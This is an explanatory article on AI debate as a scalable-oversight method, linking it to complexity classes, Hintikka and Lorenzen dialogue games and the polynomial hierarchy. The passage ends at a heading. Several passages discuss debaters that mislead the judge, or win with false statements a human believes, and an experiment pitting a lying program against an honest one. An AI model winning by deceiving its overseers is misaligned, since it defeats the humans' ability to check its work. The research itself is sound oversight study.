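# Debate, interactive proofs and PSPACE: what complexity theory says about AI debate

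## The debate proposal and the complexity classes that measure it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using this method for training. The systems would debate each other many times and earn reward for winning. The researchers hoped the systems would learn to give honest answers because dishonest ones would lose.

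The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and list the laws the company has broken. An expert could check the list by reading everything, but that is a lot of work for one training example. A procedure that let the judge reach the right verdict with little work would be useful. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. For an idealised version of debate, it establishes exactly how hard a question can get before such a judge, helped by two strong and partisan debaters, starts to get it wrong.

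### The game in five steps

Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

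"AI safety via debate" illustrates the proposal with a choice of holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge never sees a survey of beaches, temperatures and air fares. The transcript is a single path through a large tree of possible arguments, and it is evidence about the whole tree only because each debater had a strong incentive to attack the other's weakest points.

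All of this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving, Christiano and Amodei call their central claim. They consider whether it holds in any particular setting to be an empirical question.

### A program in place of the person

Nobody can prove a theorem about how a person weighs Bali against Alaska, so Irving and colleagues replace the human with a program, $H$, that takes the question and the transcript as input and outputs one bit. $H$ may be any program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the question's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$ for a question of $n$ characters. Whoever sets up the debate picks $H$ to suit the kind of question. In this model, questions have yes-or-no answers, and one debater argues for yes and the other for no.

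The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the analysis assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater always makes the best move against every possible reply. These idealisations make debate look better than it would be in practice, since a judge modelled as a program is not affected by fatigue or rhetoric, and an unlimited debater never overlooks a winning move. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to achieve everything it allows.

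### Problems and classes

Complexity theory classifies decision problems, which are infinite families of yes-or-no questions of growing size. It has little to offer on a single question, such as whether the first player can force a win at checkers, because the answer is fixed and a program can simply print it. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) uses checkers to explain that the ordinary 8 × 8 board has finitely many positions, so the theory becomes useful only when the rules are generalised to a board of N × N squares. A complexity class is the set of all decision problems that some program can solve within a given bound on time or memory, where the bound depends on the length $n$ of the question.

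**P** is the class of problems that a program can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. Examples include checking whether a pile of receipts adds up to more than a budget and deciding whether a number is prime. For primality, the input length is the number of digits, so trying every possible divisor takes exponential time, and polynomial-time algorithms have to use less obvious methods.

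**NP** is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may be much harder. Fortnow's everyday example, in the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone given the list of names can verify it by checking 44,850 pairs, but without the list, no known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. The standard formal example is satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a formula built from them with "and", "or" and "not" true. In terms of oversight, the judge can settle problems in P without help. For problems in NP, a single adviser with no opponent can prove a yes answer to the judge by supplying the certificate.

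**PSPACE** is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can reuse memory but not time. For example, a program can count the primes below $2^n$ by testing the numbers one after another, which takes at least $2^n$ steps, but the running count never needs more than about $n$ bits. One PSPACE problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win at Go on an N × N board with a polynomial limit on the number of moves. The formal example is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. This is like SAT, except that "there is" and "for every" can alternate in front of the formula. Their order matters. "For every $y$ there is an $x$ equal to $y$" is true, but "There is an $x$ such that every $y$ equals $x$" is false, because whoever picks $y$ after $x$ can pick the other value.

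**EXP** is the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to some polynomial in $n$. Checkers on an N × N board with no limit on the number of moves is in EXP. So is deciding whether a given program stops within $t$ steps, where $t$ is written in ordinary digits. Running the program for up to $t$ steps gives the answer, but this can take exponential time because $t$ is exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it.

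**NEXP** is to EXP as NP is to P. Every yes answer has a certificate that a program can check in exponential time, and the certificate itself may be exponentially long. For example, a customer might ask whether copies of the patterned square tiles in a shop's catalogue can cover a square floor of side N with all touching edges matching. A floor plan proves that they can, but if N has thirty digits, nobody could write the plan down. A formal example uses a map so large that its only description is a short program that computes whether country $i$ borders country $j$. The question is whether three colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours.

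Each class contains the one before it:

$$\mathrm{P} \subseteq \mathrm{NP} \subseteq \mathrm{PSPACE} \subseteq \mathrm{EXP} \subseteq \mathrm{NEXP}$$

The first and last inclusions hold because a program that can solve a problem outright doesn't need a certificate. NP lies inside PSPACE because a program with polynomial memory can try every short certificate one at a time, erasing each before trying the next. A program with polynomial memory also has only exponentially many possible states. If it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will loop forever, so PSPACE lies inside EXP.

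### Four words that carry the theory

A problem is *hard* for a class if each problem in the class has a polynomial-time program that translates its questions into questions of the hard problem with the same yes-or-no answers. A fast method for the hard problem would then give a fast method for every problem in the class. Calling a problem NP-hard therefore means that it is at least as difficult as anything in NP, but does not establish how difficult that is.

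A problem is *complete* for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it. SAT and tens of thousands of other problems are NP-complete, and determining the truth of quantified Boolean formulas is PSPACE-complete. Generalised checkers illustrates the difference between hardness and completeness. As Fortnow recounts, researchers first proved it PSPACE-hard. It would be PSPACE-complete if the number of turns had a polynomial limit, but the rules contain no such limit, and in 1984 Robson proved the game EXP-complete. A judge that can handle one PSPACE-complete problem can handle everything in PSPACE, because it can first translate any other PSPACE problem into that one.

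Complexity classes measure the *worst case*. A program counts as fast only if it is fast on every question of a given length, and as correct only if it answers all of them correctly. A worst-case guarantee is strong because it covers even questions that an adversary picked to cause trouble. A hardness result implies only that some questions are difficult, and those may not be questions anybody asks. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that P and NP could well differ while existing programs for SAT continue to work well on the problems people care about.

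The measures are also *asymptotic*. They describe how the required time or memory grows as questions get longer, not how much is needed at any particular length. In the Facebook example, if the group size is fixed at 300, trying every group among $n$ users takes about $n^{300}$ steps. That is a polynomial, so this version of the problem is formally in P, but it is still hopeless in practice. The NP-complete version has the group size as part of the question. Bounds for a specific length exist but are rare. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed that a circuit for deciding which 616-character sentences are true in a certain theory of the natural numbers would need more than $10^{123}$ gates. Stockmeyer calculated that gates the size of protons would fill the known universe.

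### What it means for a protocol to reach a class

A protocol is the set of rules for the exchange: who speaks when, what each party may see, and how the judge decides. It reaches a class $\mathcal{C}$ if the following holds, where $q \in L$ means that the right answer to question $q$ of problem $L$ is yes:

$$\forall L \in \mathcal{C} \;\; \exists H \;\; \forall q: \quad q \in L \iff \text{the debater arguing yes can force a win before } H$$

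Irving and colleagues proved that for each problem in PSPACE, there is one judge that gives the right verdict on every question of that problem under optimal play. The number of statements in these debates is polynomial in the length of the question.

The order matters as much here as it did with $x$ and $y$. The judge is chosen after the problem and before the question. If "there is a judge" came first, the claim would be that one program can judge every problem. Read literally, that is impossible, because the same string of characters can have the answer yes in one problem and no in another. Completeness helps somewhat, because a single judge for quantified Boolean formulas works for all of PSPACE if someone first translates each question into such a formula. But the translator still has to be tailored to each problem. An organisation that runs debates before its own staff has more or less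 one kind of judge for everything, and the theorem does not guarantee that those people resemble the right $H$.

The other condition is optimal play. In the idealised game, the debater on the correct side has a winning strategy and uses it. Guan and colleagues say that debate assumes one of the two systems is truthful. If both debaters miss the winning strategy, or both prefer to mislead the judge, the definition guarantees nothing.

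### Which classes are known to differ

The chain of inclusions allows neighbouring classes to be equal, and whether they are matters a good deal for debate. If PSPACE equalled P, the judge could decide every question in PSPACE alone, and the debaters would be unnecessary.

| Pair | State in December 2026 | Consequence for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| P and NP | open | if equal, the judge can find certificates without an adviser |
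| P and PSPACE | open | if equal, the judge needs no debaters |
| NP and PSPACE | open | if equal, one adviser with a short certificate does as well as two debaters |
| PSPACE and EXP | open | if equal, debate already decides generalised checkers |
| EXP and NEXP | open | if equal, exponentially long certificates add nothing |
| P and EXP | different | some problems are beyond the judge alone |
| NP and NEXP | different | some problems are beyond the judge with one adviser |

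The separations in the last two rows rest on diagonalisation, a technique that Hartmanis and Stearns brought to complexity theory. It constructs a problem by simulating every program that runs within the smaller time bound and giving the opposite answer to each. Since P and EXP differ, at least one class in the chain from P to EXP must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody knows which. Irving and colleagues write the class of counting problems, #P, as strictly smaller than PSPACE, though this too is an unproven belief. A proof would also separate P from PSPACE.

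These entries need a date because AI systems have settled so much of the field this year. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow repeated in Computational Complexity that he believes the two differ and does not expect to live to see a proof. No one had proved that P equals PSPACE either, since that would imply P = NP. The nearest recent advance towards proving that P and PSPACE differ is the theorem VP ≠ VNP, which separates algebraic counterparts of P and NP, classes of polynomials computed by addition and multiplication alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of it on 23 November. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that complexity theorists had thought of the theorem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional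 classes. Algebraic circuits may just be much weaker than ordinary computation.

The exponential time hypothesis, by contrast, has fallen. Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced it in 1999 as a sharper form of P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, each of them an "or" of three variables or their negations. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. In late October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats this. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, for a formula with $m$ conditions, as

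$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

where $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. A second algorithm, in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), followed within a day or so. Both companies' results come with computer-checked proofs.

The new running time is still far above any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open, and the algorithm brings nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman. The speed-up is also purely asymptotic. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's best version amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, which covers every formula that any computer could store. None of the classes in the table has changed. However, the exponential time hypothesis can no longer support an argument that a judge could not do some task alone. That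 conclusion may still be true, but it needs another proof.

### The steps of the work

Determining what a debate protocol can verify, and how much that result matters, requires several choices, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

1. Turn the claim into a game in which one player defends it and the other attacks.
2. Fix the number of turns.
3. Prove which class the protocol reaches, and that it reaches nothing beyond.
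4. Decide whether the judge faces one debater or two, and what each may see of the other's messages.
5. Compare the class with those that rival oversight proposals reach.
6. Put human judgment back in the judge's place and check which proofs survive.
7. Limit the debaters to computations they could actually carry out.
8. Budget how much the judge reads, and allow for wrong verdicts.
9. Test the assumptions on programs, people and language models, and decide how much of a worst-case, asymptotic theorem carries over to the system at hand.

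## Turning a claim into a two-player game: the precedents in logic

A debate about a claim needs rules for what each player may do. If the claim is "on every night this week a nurse is available", for example, someone must decide whether the debater defending it or the opponent chooses which night to examine. Logicians worked out such rules for each logical word, such as "and", "not" and "every", decades before anyone proposed AI debate. Under their rules, whether a sentence is true depends on which player can win a game about it.

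### A game about the facts

In the early 1930s Alfred Tarski defined truth by reducing each sentence to simpler ones. "For every $x$ there is a $y$ such that $R(x,y)$" is true if, for every object $a$, "there is a $y$ such that $R(a,y)$" is true, and so on. In the late 1950s Leon Henkin noticed that this method fails for infinitely long sentences, because one never finishes removing the quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"). He suggested imagining two people taking turns choosing the objects. Jaakko Hintikka soon extended the idea to the other logical words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, Charles Sanders Peirce had already in 1898 explained the difference between "every" and "some" by asking who chooses the object.

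Hintikka's game needs a sentence and a model, which is a list of the objects that exist and the basic facts about them. Logicians often call the players Eloise and Abelard. At first, Eloise defends the sentence and Abelard attacks it.

| Sentence | Who moves | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ ("and") | attacker | picks $\varphi$ or $\psi$; play continues with that half |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ ("or") | defender | picks $\varphi$ or $\psi$; play continues with that half |
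| $\forall x\,\varphi(x)$ ("for every") | attacker | names an object $a$; play continues with $\varphi(a)$ |
| $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$ ("there is") | defender | names an object $a$; play continues with $\varphi(a)$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ ("not") | nobody | the players swap roles; play continues with $\varphi$ |
| an atomic sentence, such as $R(a,b)$ | nobody | the defender wins if it is a fact in the model; otherwise the attacker wins |

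The attacker chooses when one false part or instance would make the sentence false, and the defender chooses when one true part or instance would make it true. The table has no row for "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" because it can be rewritten as "not $\varphi$, or $\psi$".

Suppose the model is this hospital rota:

| Night | On the rota | On leave |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Asha, Ben | Ben |
| Tuesday | Ben, Chen | nobody |
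| Wednesday | Asha, Chen | Asha |

Eloise claims that on every night there is a nurse who is on the rota and not on leave:

$$\forall x\,\exists y\,\big(\text{Rota}(x,y) \wedge \neg\,\text{Leave}(x,y)\big)$$

Abelard names Wednesday, and Eloise names Chen. The remaining sentence is "Chen is on the rota on Wednesday and is not on leave that night". Because the sentence joins two claims with "and", Abelard picks one of them, "Chen is not on leave". The "not" makes the players swap roles, so Abelard now has to defend "Chen is on leave on Wednesday". The leave column lists only Asha for that night, so Eloise wins.

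This game has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible plays. With 365 nights and 200 nurses it would have 146,000, but each play would still end with one look at the rota.

A single play is good evidence only if both players choose well. If Eloise had answered "Wednesday" with "Asha", Abelard would have picked "Asha is not on leave", swapped roles and won, even though Eloise's claim is true. Truth therefore has to correspond to having a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the other player does. Eloise has one, which is to name Asha for Monday, Ben for Tuesday and Chen for Wednesday.

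### Why a winning strategy amounts to truth

The theorem is that the defender of a sentence has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true in the model. The proof works up from short sentences to longer ones, showing at each stage that the defender has a winning strategy if the sentence is true and the attacker has one if it is false.

- *Atomic sentences.* The last row of the rules gives the result directly.
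- *And.* If $\varphi \wedge \psi$ is true, both halves are true, so the defender has a winning strategy for whichever half the attacker picks. If it is false, at least one half is false. The attacker picks that half and has a winning strategy from there.
- *Or.* If $\varphi \vee \psi$ is true, the defender picks a true half. If it is false, both halves are false, and the attacker wins against either choice.
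- *For every, there is.* The arguments for "and" and "or" carry over, with one case for each object instead of two.
- *Not.* If $\neg\varphi$ is true, $\varphi$ is false, so the attacker of $\varphi$ has a winning strategy. The defender of $\neg\varphi$ takes over that role after the swap. If $\neg\varphi$ is false, its attacker becomes the defender of the true sentence $\varphi$.

Both players cannot have winning strategies, because they could play them against each other and both would have to win. So the defender has one if the sentence is true and lacks one if it is false. ∎

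The argument works only if each player can see the moves made so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a two-move game in which this condition fails. Abelard picks 0 or 1, and Eloise has to pick the same number without seeing his choice. Neither player has a winning strategy, so the game does not determine whether the sentence is true or false. In an infinite model, the defender in the "for every" case also has to fix a strategy for each of infinitely many objects. This requires the axiom of choice, which isn't necessary for a finite rota.

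### A game without facts

Some sentences are true whatever the rota contains, such as "If Chen is on the rota and Asha is on leave, then Chen is on the rota." Logicians call such sentences valid. Paul Lorenzen designed a game for them. In a 1958 lecture, published in Spanish translation as *Lógica y agón* (Lorenzen, 2024), he complained that modern logic had turned from a contest into a game of patience, and he proposed to restore the opponent. He and Kuno Lorenz then worked out the rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) lists as follows.

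| Statement | Challenge | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | ask for the left or the right half | state that half |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | ask for a half | state either half |
| $\varphi \to \psi$ ("if … then") | state $\varphi$ | state $\psi$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | state $\varphi$ | none |
| $\forall x\,\varphi(x)$ | name an object $a$ | state $\varphi(a)$ |
| $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$ | ask for an example | state $\varphi(a)$ for an object $a$ of one's choice |

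The Proponent opens by stating the thesis, and the Opponent challenges it. After that, either player may challenge the other's statements, and a player who cannot move on their turn loses. In place of the model, the game has a rule that the Proponent may state an atomic sentence only if the Opponent has already stated it.

The thesis $(p \wedge q) \to p$ has the form of the sentence about Chen. The Opponent challenges it by stating $p \wedge q$. The Proponent may not state $p$ yet, so he asks for the left half. The Opponent has to state $p$, the Proponent repeats it, and the Opponent has no further move.

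As with the rota, a win in one play can be luck. The thesis $p \wedge (p \to p)$ is not valid, but the Proponent wins if the Opponent asks for the right-hand half, $p \to p$. Validity again corresponds to a winning strategy. Lorenzen's rules yield intuitionistic logic, which is stricter than ordinary (classical) logic because establishing "A or B" requires establishing A or establishing B. In 1985 Walter Felscher gave the first correct and complete proof that the Proponent has a winning strategy for exactly the theorems of this logic. *Completeness Theorems for First-Order Logic Analysed in Constructive Type Theory* matches formal derivations with winning strategies move by move. *Dialogues for proof search* (2014) uses the correspondence in Kuno, a program that proves theorems through dialogue games.

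A small change in the rules can alter which claims a player can defend. Consider "$p$ or not $p$", which classical logic accepts and intuitionistic logic does not. The Proponent may not yet state $p$, so he states $\neg p$. The Opponent challenges this by stating $p$. The Proponent could now state $p$ too, but the rules let him answer only the latest open challenge, and a challenge to a negation has no answer, so he loses. Lorenzen worked through a similar loss for the principle that "not not A" implies A, then changed the rules to let the Proponent withdraw an earlier statement and use what the Opponent has revealed since. With that permission the Proponent wins, and the game yields classical logic. In Lorenzen's game, whether a debater may revise an answer after hearing the other side therefore determines the logic.

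### Choosing between truth and validity

*Dialogue semantics versus game theoretical semantics* (1978) describes Lorenzen's dialogues as "parlour games", because the players never consult anything outside language. This is a weakness if the question is whether a company broke the law, since the answer depends on its records. It matters less if the question is whether a conclusion follows from premises that one side already accepts. Krabbe's *Dialogue Logic Restituted* defends Lorenzen's rules for this second use. In his example, a critic needs only a theist's concessions to argue that the theist is committed to a stone that an omnipotent God cannot lift. Lorenzen's dialogues are still closely related to Hintikka's games. For classical logic, Rahman and Tulenheimo's *From games to dialogues and back* established an exact connection between Hintikka's games and a version of the dialogues.

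The choice also affects how hard it is to work out who wins. In the table, a propositional formula has no quantifiers, and a first-order sentence may quantify over objects.

| Question | Cost of deciding it |
|---|---|
| Is this first-order sentence true in this finite model? | PSPACE-complete; polynomial time if the sentence is fixed and only the model grows |
| Is this propositional formula valid in intuitionistic logic? | PSPACE-complete |
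| Is this first-order sentence valid? | undecidable: no program answers every case correctly |

A program can decide whether a sentence is true in a finite model by trying every play of the game and storing only the current one. With $k$ quantifiers and $N$ objects there are up to $N^k$ plays, but storing one takes only about $k \log_2 N$ bits, so the problem is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, because quantified Boolean formulas are the special case of a model with two objects. If the sentence is fixed, $k$ is a constant and $N^k$ is polynomial in $N$. The rota claim has $k = 2$, so a judge able to read the whole rota could check it without debaters. Debaters become useful when there are many quantifiers or the model is too large for the judge to read.

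Richard Statman proved in 1979 that deciding whether a formula of intuitionistic propositional logic is valid is PSPACE-complete. The same problem for classical propositional logic is probably easier, because one assignment of true and false to the variables is enough to show that a formula is not valid.

No algorithm can decide first-order validity, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid sentence, but it may never stop if the sentence is not valid. So no debate with a polynomial number of turns and a polynomial-time judge can settle every such question, because otherwise a program could decide validity by trying all the plays of that debate. Anyone who wants to debate such questions therefore has to restrict them first, for example by asking whether a proof below a given length exists.

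### Rules that reward something other than truth

A game can have precise rules and skilful players and still reveal nothing about the facts. The medieval disputations called *obligationes*, widespread in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, are an example. In the most common kind, the respondent agrees to defend a statement that is usually false. The opponent then puts forward other statements, and the respondent must concede, deny or doubt each one. Under Walter Burley's rules, he concedes whatever follows from the starting statement and his answers so far, and denies whatever contradicts them. He answers anything else according to what he knows about the world.

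The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* illustrates these rules with the starting statement that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. If the opponent first proposes that Atlanta lies south of the Mason–Dixon line, the respondent has to concede it because it is true. He then has to concede that the capital of Pennsylvania lies south of the line, because that follows. If the opponent proposes the same two statements in reverse order, the respondent has to deny both, and he has still followed the rules. When the starting statement $p$ is known to be false, the opponent can make the respondent concede any statement $q$ that is consistent with it. The opponent first proposes "not $p$, or $q$", which the respondent has to concede, and then $q$, which now follows.

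Under Roger Swyneshed's rival rules, from the 1330s, the respondent tests each statement against the starting statement alone. The order of the statements then doesn't matter, but the respondent may have to concede statements that cannot all be true.

In AI debate too, it is a warning sign if the result depends on who speaks first. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a simplified debate in which the debaters reveal facts one at a time and the judge estimates a number. If swapping the speaking order changes the estimate under optimal play by $\delta$, the worst-case error is at least $\delta/2$. Someone running debates could make the same comparison without knowing the right answer. But a small change does not show that the estimate is right, since both orders may lead to the same mistake.

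Charles Hamblin's formal dialectic, from his book *Fallacies* (1970), sets rules for how speakers must answer for what they have said. Each speaker has a public list of commitments, and everything they assert is added to it (Walton, 2011, *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*). A speaker who is asked "Why A?" can reply in only three ways: assert A, disown it, or offer a reason B together with "if B then A". A speaker committed to both A and not-A can be told to resolve the conflict. These rules expose inconsistency, but a speaker can follow all of them and still lie consistently.

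Debate needs something similar, because a judge who checks only one detail has to know which larger claim depends on it. Kovařík and Carey imagine a dispute over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, with a judge who can inspect a single pixel. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a white cat's collar. Such claims commit the debaters to predictions about particular pixels, and eventually one is specific enough for the judge to check.

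### How close these games come to AI debate

The logicians' games are precursors of AI debate in structure, but none of these works documents that they influenced the 2018 debate proposal. The closest link comes a year later, when Kovařík and Carey recommended Henry Prakken's formal account of persuasion dialogues as a language for describing how arguments change the debaters' commitments. They also cited Giorgi Japaridze's work on game semantics as an example of turning theorem proving into a game.

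Hintikka's semantic game is the precedent closest in structure to debate, because in both, one line of play between opponents stands for a whole tree of possible plays. The final check in Hintikka's game is a lookup, whereas the judge in the complexity model may run any polynomial-time program on the whole transcript.

The logicians had no reason to make the judge weaker than the players. Lorenzen's game has no judge, since a player loses by running out of moves. The proof games that Pavel Pudlák described in 2000 do limit resources, but the limit applies to one of the players. A prosecutor questions a lying defendant and tries to catch him in a contradiction, but sometimes has to drop items from the record for lack of memory. Pudlák takes for granted that the prosecutor can win and asks how much memory that requires.

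Logical games and AI debate also differ in the players' motives. In an exchange with Krabbe on the foundations of dialogue logic, Wilfrid Hodges argued that logical games supply helpful metaphors but explain little, and that some of the standard stories about competing players do not work. Hintikka, for instance, cast the attacker as a hostile Nature, although nothing in his theorem depends on what Nature wants. In AI debate the competition is real, because training rewards the system that wins. But training has to find the strategies that the logicians only needed to prove existed, and it rewards whatever persuades the judge. Eloise cannot win by misdescribing the rota, because the rota settles the last move, but a debater can win with a false statement if a human judge believes it.

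## Choosing the number of turns: the polynomial hierarchy

In Hintikka's game the sentence fixes how many choices the players make, but in AI debate somebody has to set the number of turns. Every turn takes the judge's time, but a debate with too few turns can end with the wrong debater ahead. The polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer introduced in 1972, measures what each extra turn adds.

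### One more turn, one more level

Suppose the judge is again a polynomial-time program $H$, Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. With no turns, the judge computes $H(q)$ alone and can decide the problems in P. With one turn, Alice supplies a statement $x$ of polynomial length and wins if $H(q,x)=1$. This is NP, with $x$ as the certificate. With two turns, Bob reads $x$ and replies with $y$, so Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply:

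$$q \in L \iff \exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

The problems of this form make up $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$, the second level of the hierarchy. Each further turn adds one quantifier and moves up one level. Irving and colleagues pair the levels with methods of machine learning:

| Turns | Condition for a yes answer | Class | Machine learning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)$ | P | supervised learning |
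| 1 | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP = $\Sigma_1\mathrm{P}$ | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | $\exists x\,\forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ | two-round games |
| $n$ (fixed) | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots,x_{n-1})$ | $\Sigma_n\mathrm{P}$ | $n$-round games |
| polynomial in the length of $q$ | the same, with a growing number of quantifiers | PSPACE | games with a variable number of rounds |

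The last column is about where the training signal comes from. In supervised learning, a person provides the answers, so the system cannot do better than what that person can work out, except by averaging out random errors. In reinforcement learning, the person only has to score answers, which may be much easier than finding them. In a game, a second system helps the person score answers by looking for flaws in them.

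The pairing is loose, because the classes assume perfect players. A person can recognise a satisfying assignment for a formula, but reinforcement learning may not find one. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to the longer games, where a winning strategy may exist but be impossible to find. They construct debate problems that two opposed debaters cannot learn at all, although two cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes.

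### What the second turn buys

Meyer and Stockmeyer arrived at the hierarchy while trying to classify a practical question, whether a Boolean formula is already as short as it can be. Take a burglar alarm that sounds if the door is open ($d$) and it is night ($n$), or if the door is open and the owner is away ($a$):

$$(d \wedge n) \vee (d \wedge a)$$

This formula mentions variables four times. Alice claims that three mentions are enough for a formula that does the same.

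1. Alice offers $d \wedge (n \vee a)$.
2. Bob names a situation in which the two formulas supposedly differ.
3. The judge counts the mentions in Alice's formula and evaluates both formulas in Bob's situation.

Bob loses, because the formulas agree in all eight situations. If Alice instead claims that two mentions are enough, her formula has to leave out one of the three variables, and each variable affects the alarm in some situation. If she offers $d \wedge n$, for example, Bob can name an open door in the daytime with the owner away, where the original alarm sounds and Alice's does not. With 100 variables there would be $2^{100}$ situations, but the judge would still check only the one Bob names.

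Alice's formula is not a certificate by itself. Without Bob, the judge would have to rule out a difference in every situation, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that.

The problem is also as hard as any at the second level. Garey and Johnson listed this as an open question in 1979. David Buchfuhrer and Christopher Umans proved the problem complete in *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008), but only under Turing reductions, in which the translating program may consult a solver for the minimisation problem many times. *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions* (Jaakkola, 2026) gives a proof, discovered by the AI model GPT-Sol-6.1, that a single translated question is enough, so a single debate about the length of a formula can replace any two-turn debate. Jaakkola came to the problem from explainable AI. If a formula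 represents a classifier, the shortest equivalent formula is one natural candidate for a complete explanation of the classifier's behaviour.

Many other second-level problems involve an attacker and a defender. For example, can a social network suspend 50 accounts so that no 300 of the remaining users are all friends with one another? Alice names the accounts, and Bob looks for a surviving group of 300. According to *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023), integer-programming solvers have sometimes done very well on NP-complete problems, which take one turn, but are not very successful on the harder two-turn problems of this kind.

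A third turn lets Alice respond to what Bob has chosen. In one problem from learning theory, a circuit describes a family of yes-or-no classifiers, and Alice claims that the family can label some set of $k$ examples in every possible way. She names the examples, Bob assigns each a label, and Alice must then name a classifier that produces exactly those labels. The largest $k$ for which she can win is the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of how much data learning requires. Fortnow lists this problem as complete for the third level.

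### Who speaks first

In a debate, the quantifiers appear in the order in which the debaters speak. Suppose Alice chooses a bit $x$, her opponent chooses a bit $y$, and the judge always picks Alice as the winner if the bits differ. "For every $y$ there is an $x$ with $x \neq y$" is true, so Alice wins when she speaks second. "There is an $x$ such that for every $y$, $x \neq y$" is false, so with the same judge she loses when she speaks first.

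With the number of statements held fixed, speaking later never hurts a perfect player. If Alice has a statement that beats every reply, she can make the same statement after hearing Bob, so

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y) \;\Longrightarrow\; \forall y\,\exists x\; H(q,x,y)$$

Moving second was an advantage in a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which an honest program and a lying one took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. With four pixels, the honest program won 68.4% of games when the liar went first and 51.0% when the honest program did. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the figures were 86.7% and 83.8%, so this requirement cut the effect of the order from 17.4 percentage points to 2.9.

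If Bob opens, the conditions begin with "for every" and the classes are written $\Pi_n\mathrm{P}$. The wording of the claim usually determines who opens. Alice opens when she claims that something exists, such as a shorter formula. When she claims that a formula is already the shortest, Bob opens by offering a shorter one, and Alice answers with an input on which the two formulas differ. Picking the wrong opener adds at most one turn, because the debate can begin with an extra statement that the judge ignores. Therefore $\Sigma_n\mathrm{P} \subseteq \Pi_{n+1}\mathrm{P}$.

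For some problems either order works. The textbook draft *Computational Complexity* by Arora and Barak (2007) gives the example of finding the exact size of the largest independent set in a network, a set of points with no links between them. Alice might claim, for instance, that the largest group of mutual strangers at a party has exactly 12 members. She has to name 12 mutual strangers, and Bob has to name 13 to refute her. Neither choice depends on the other, so the problem belongs to both $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ and $\Pi_2\mathrm{P}$.

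When the order affects the result and nothing in the question justifies it, Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- *Simultaneous statements.* This makes the game symmetric, but it may be noisier or harder to learn. In the game with two bits, each debater could do no better than guess at random.
- *Two debates with the order swapped.* The judge compares the performances overall and has twice as much to read.
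- *A handicap.* In Go the second player receives 6.5 extra points. Debate could use something similar if judges gave graded scores, though it is unclear how to ask for them.

### Certifying yes and no

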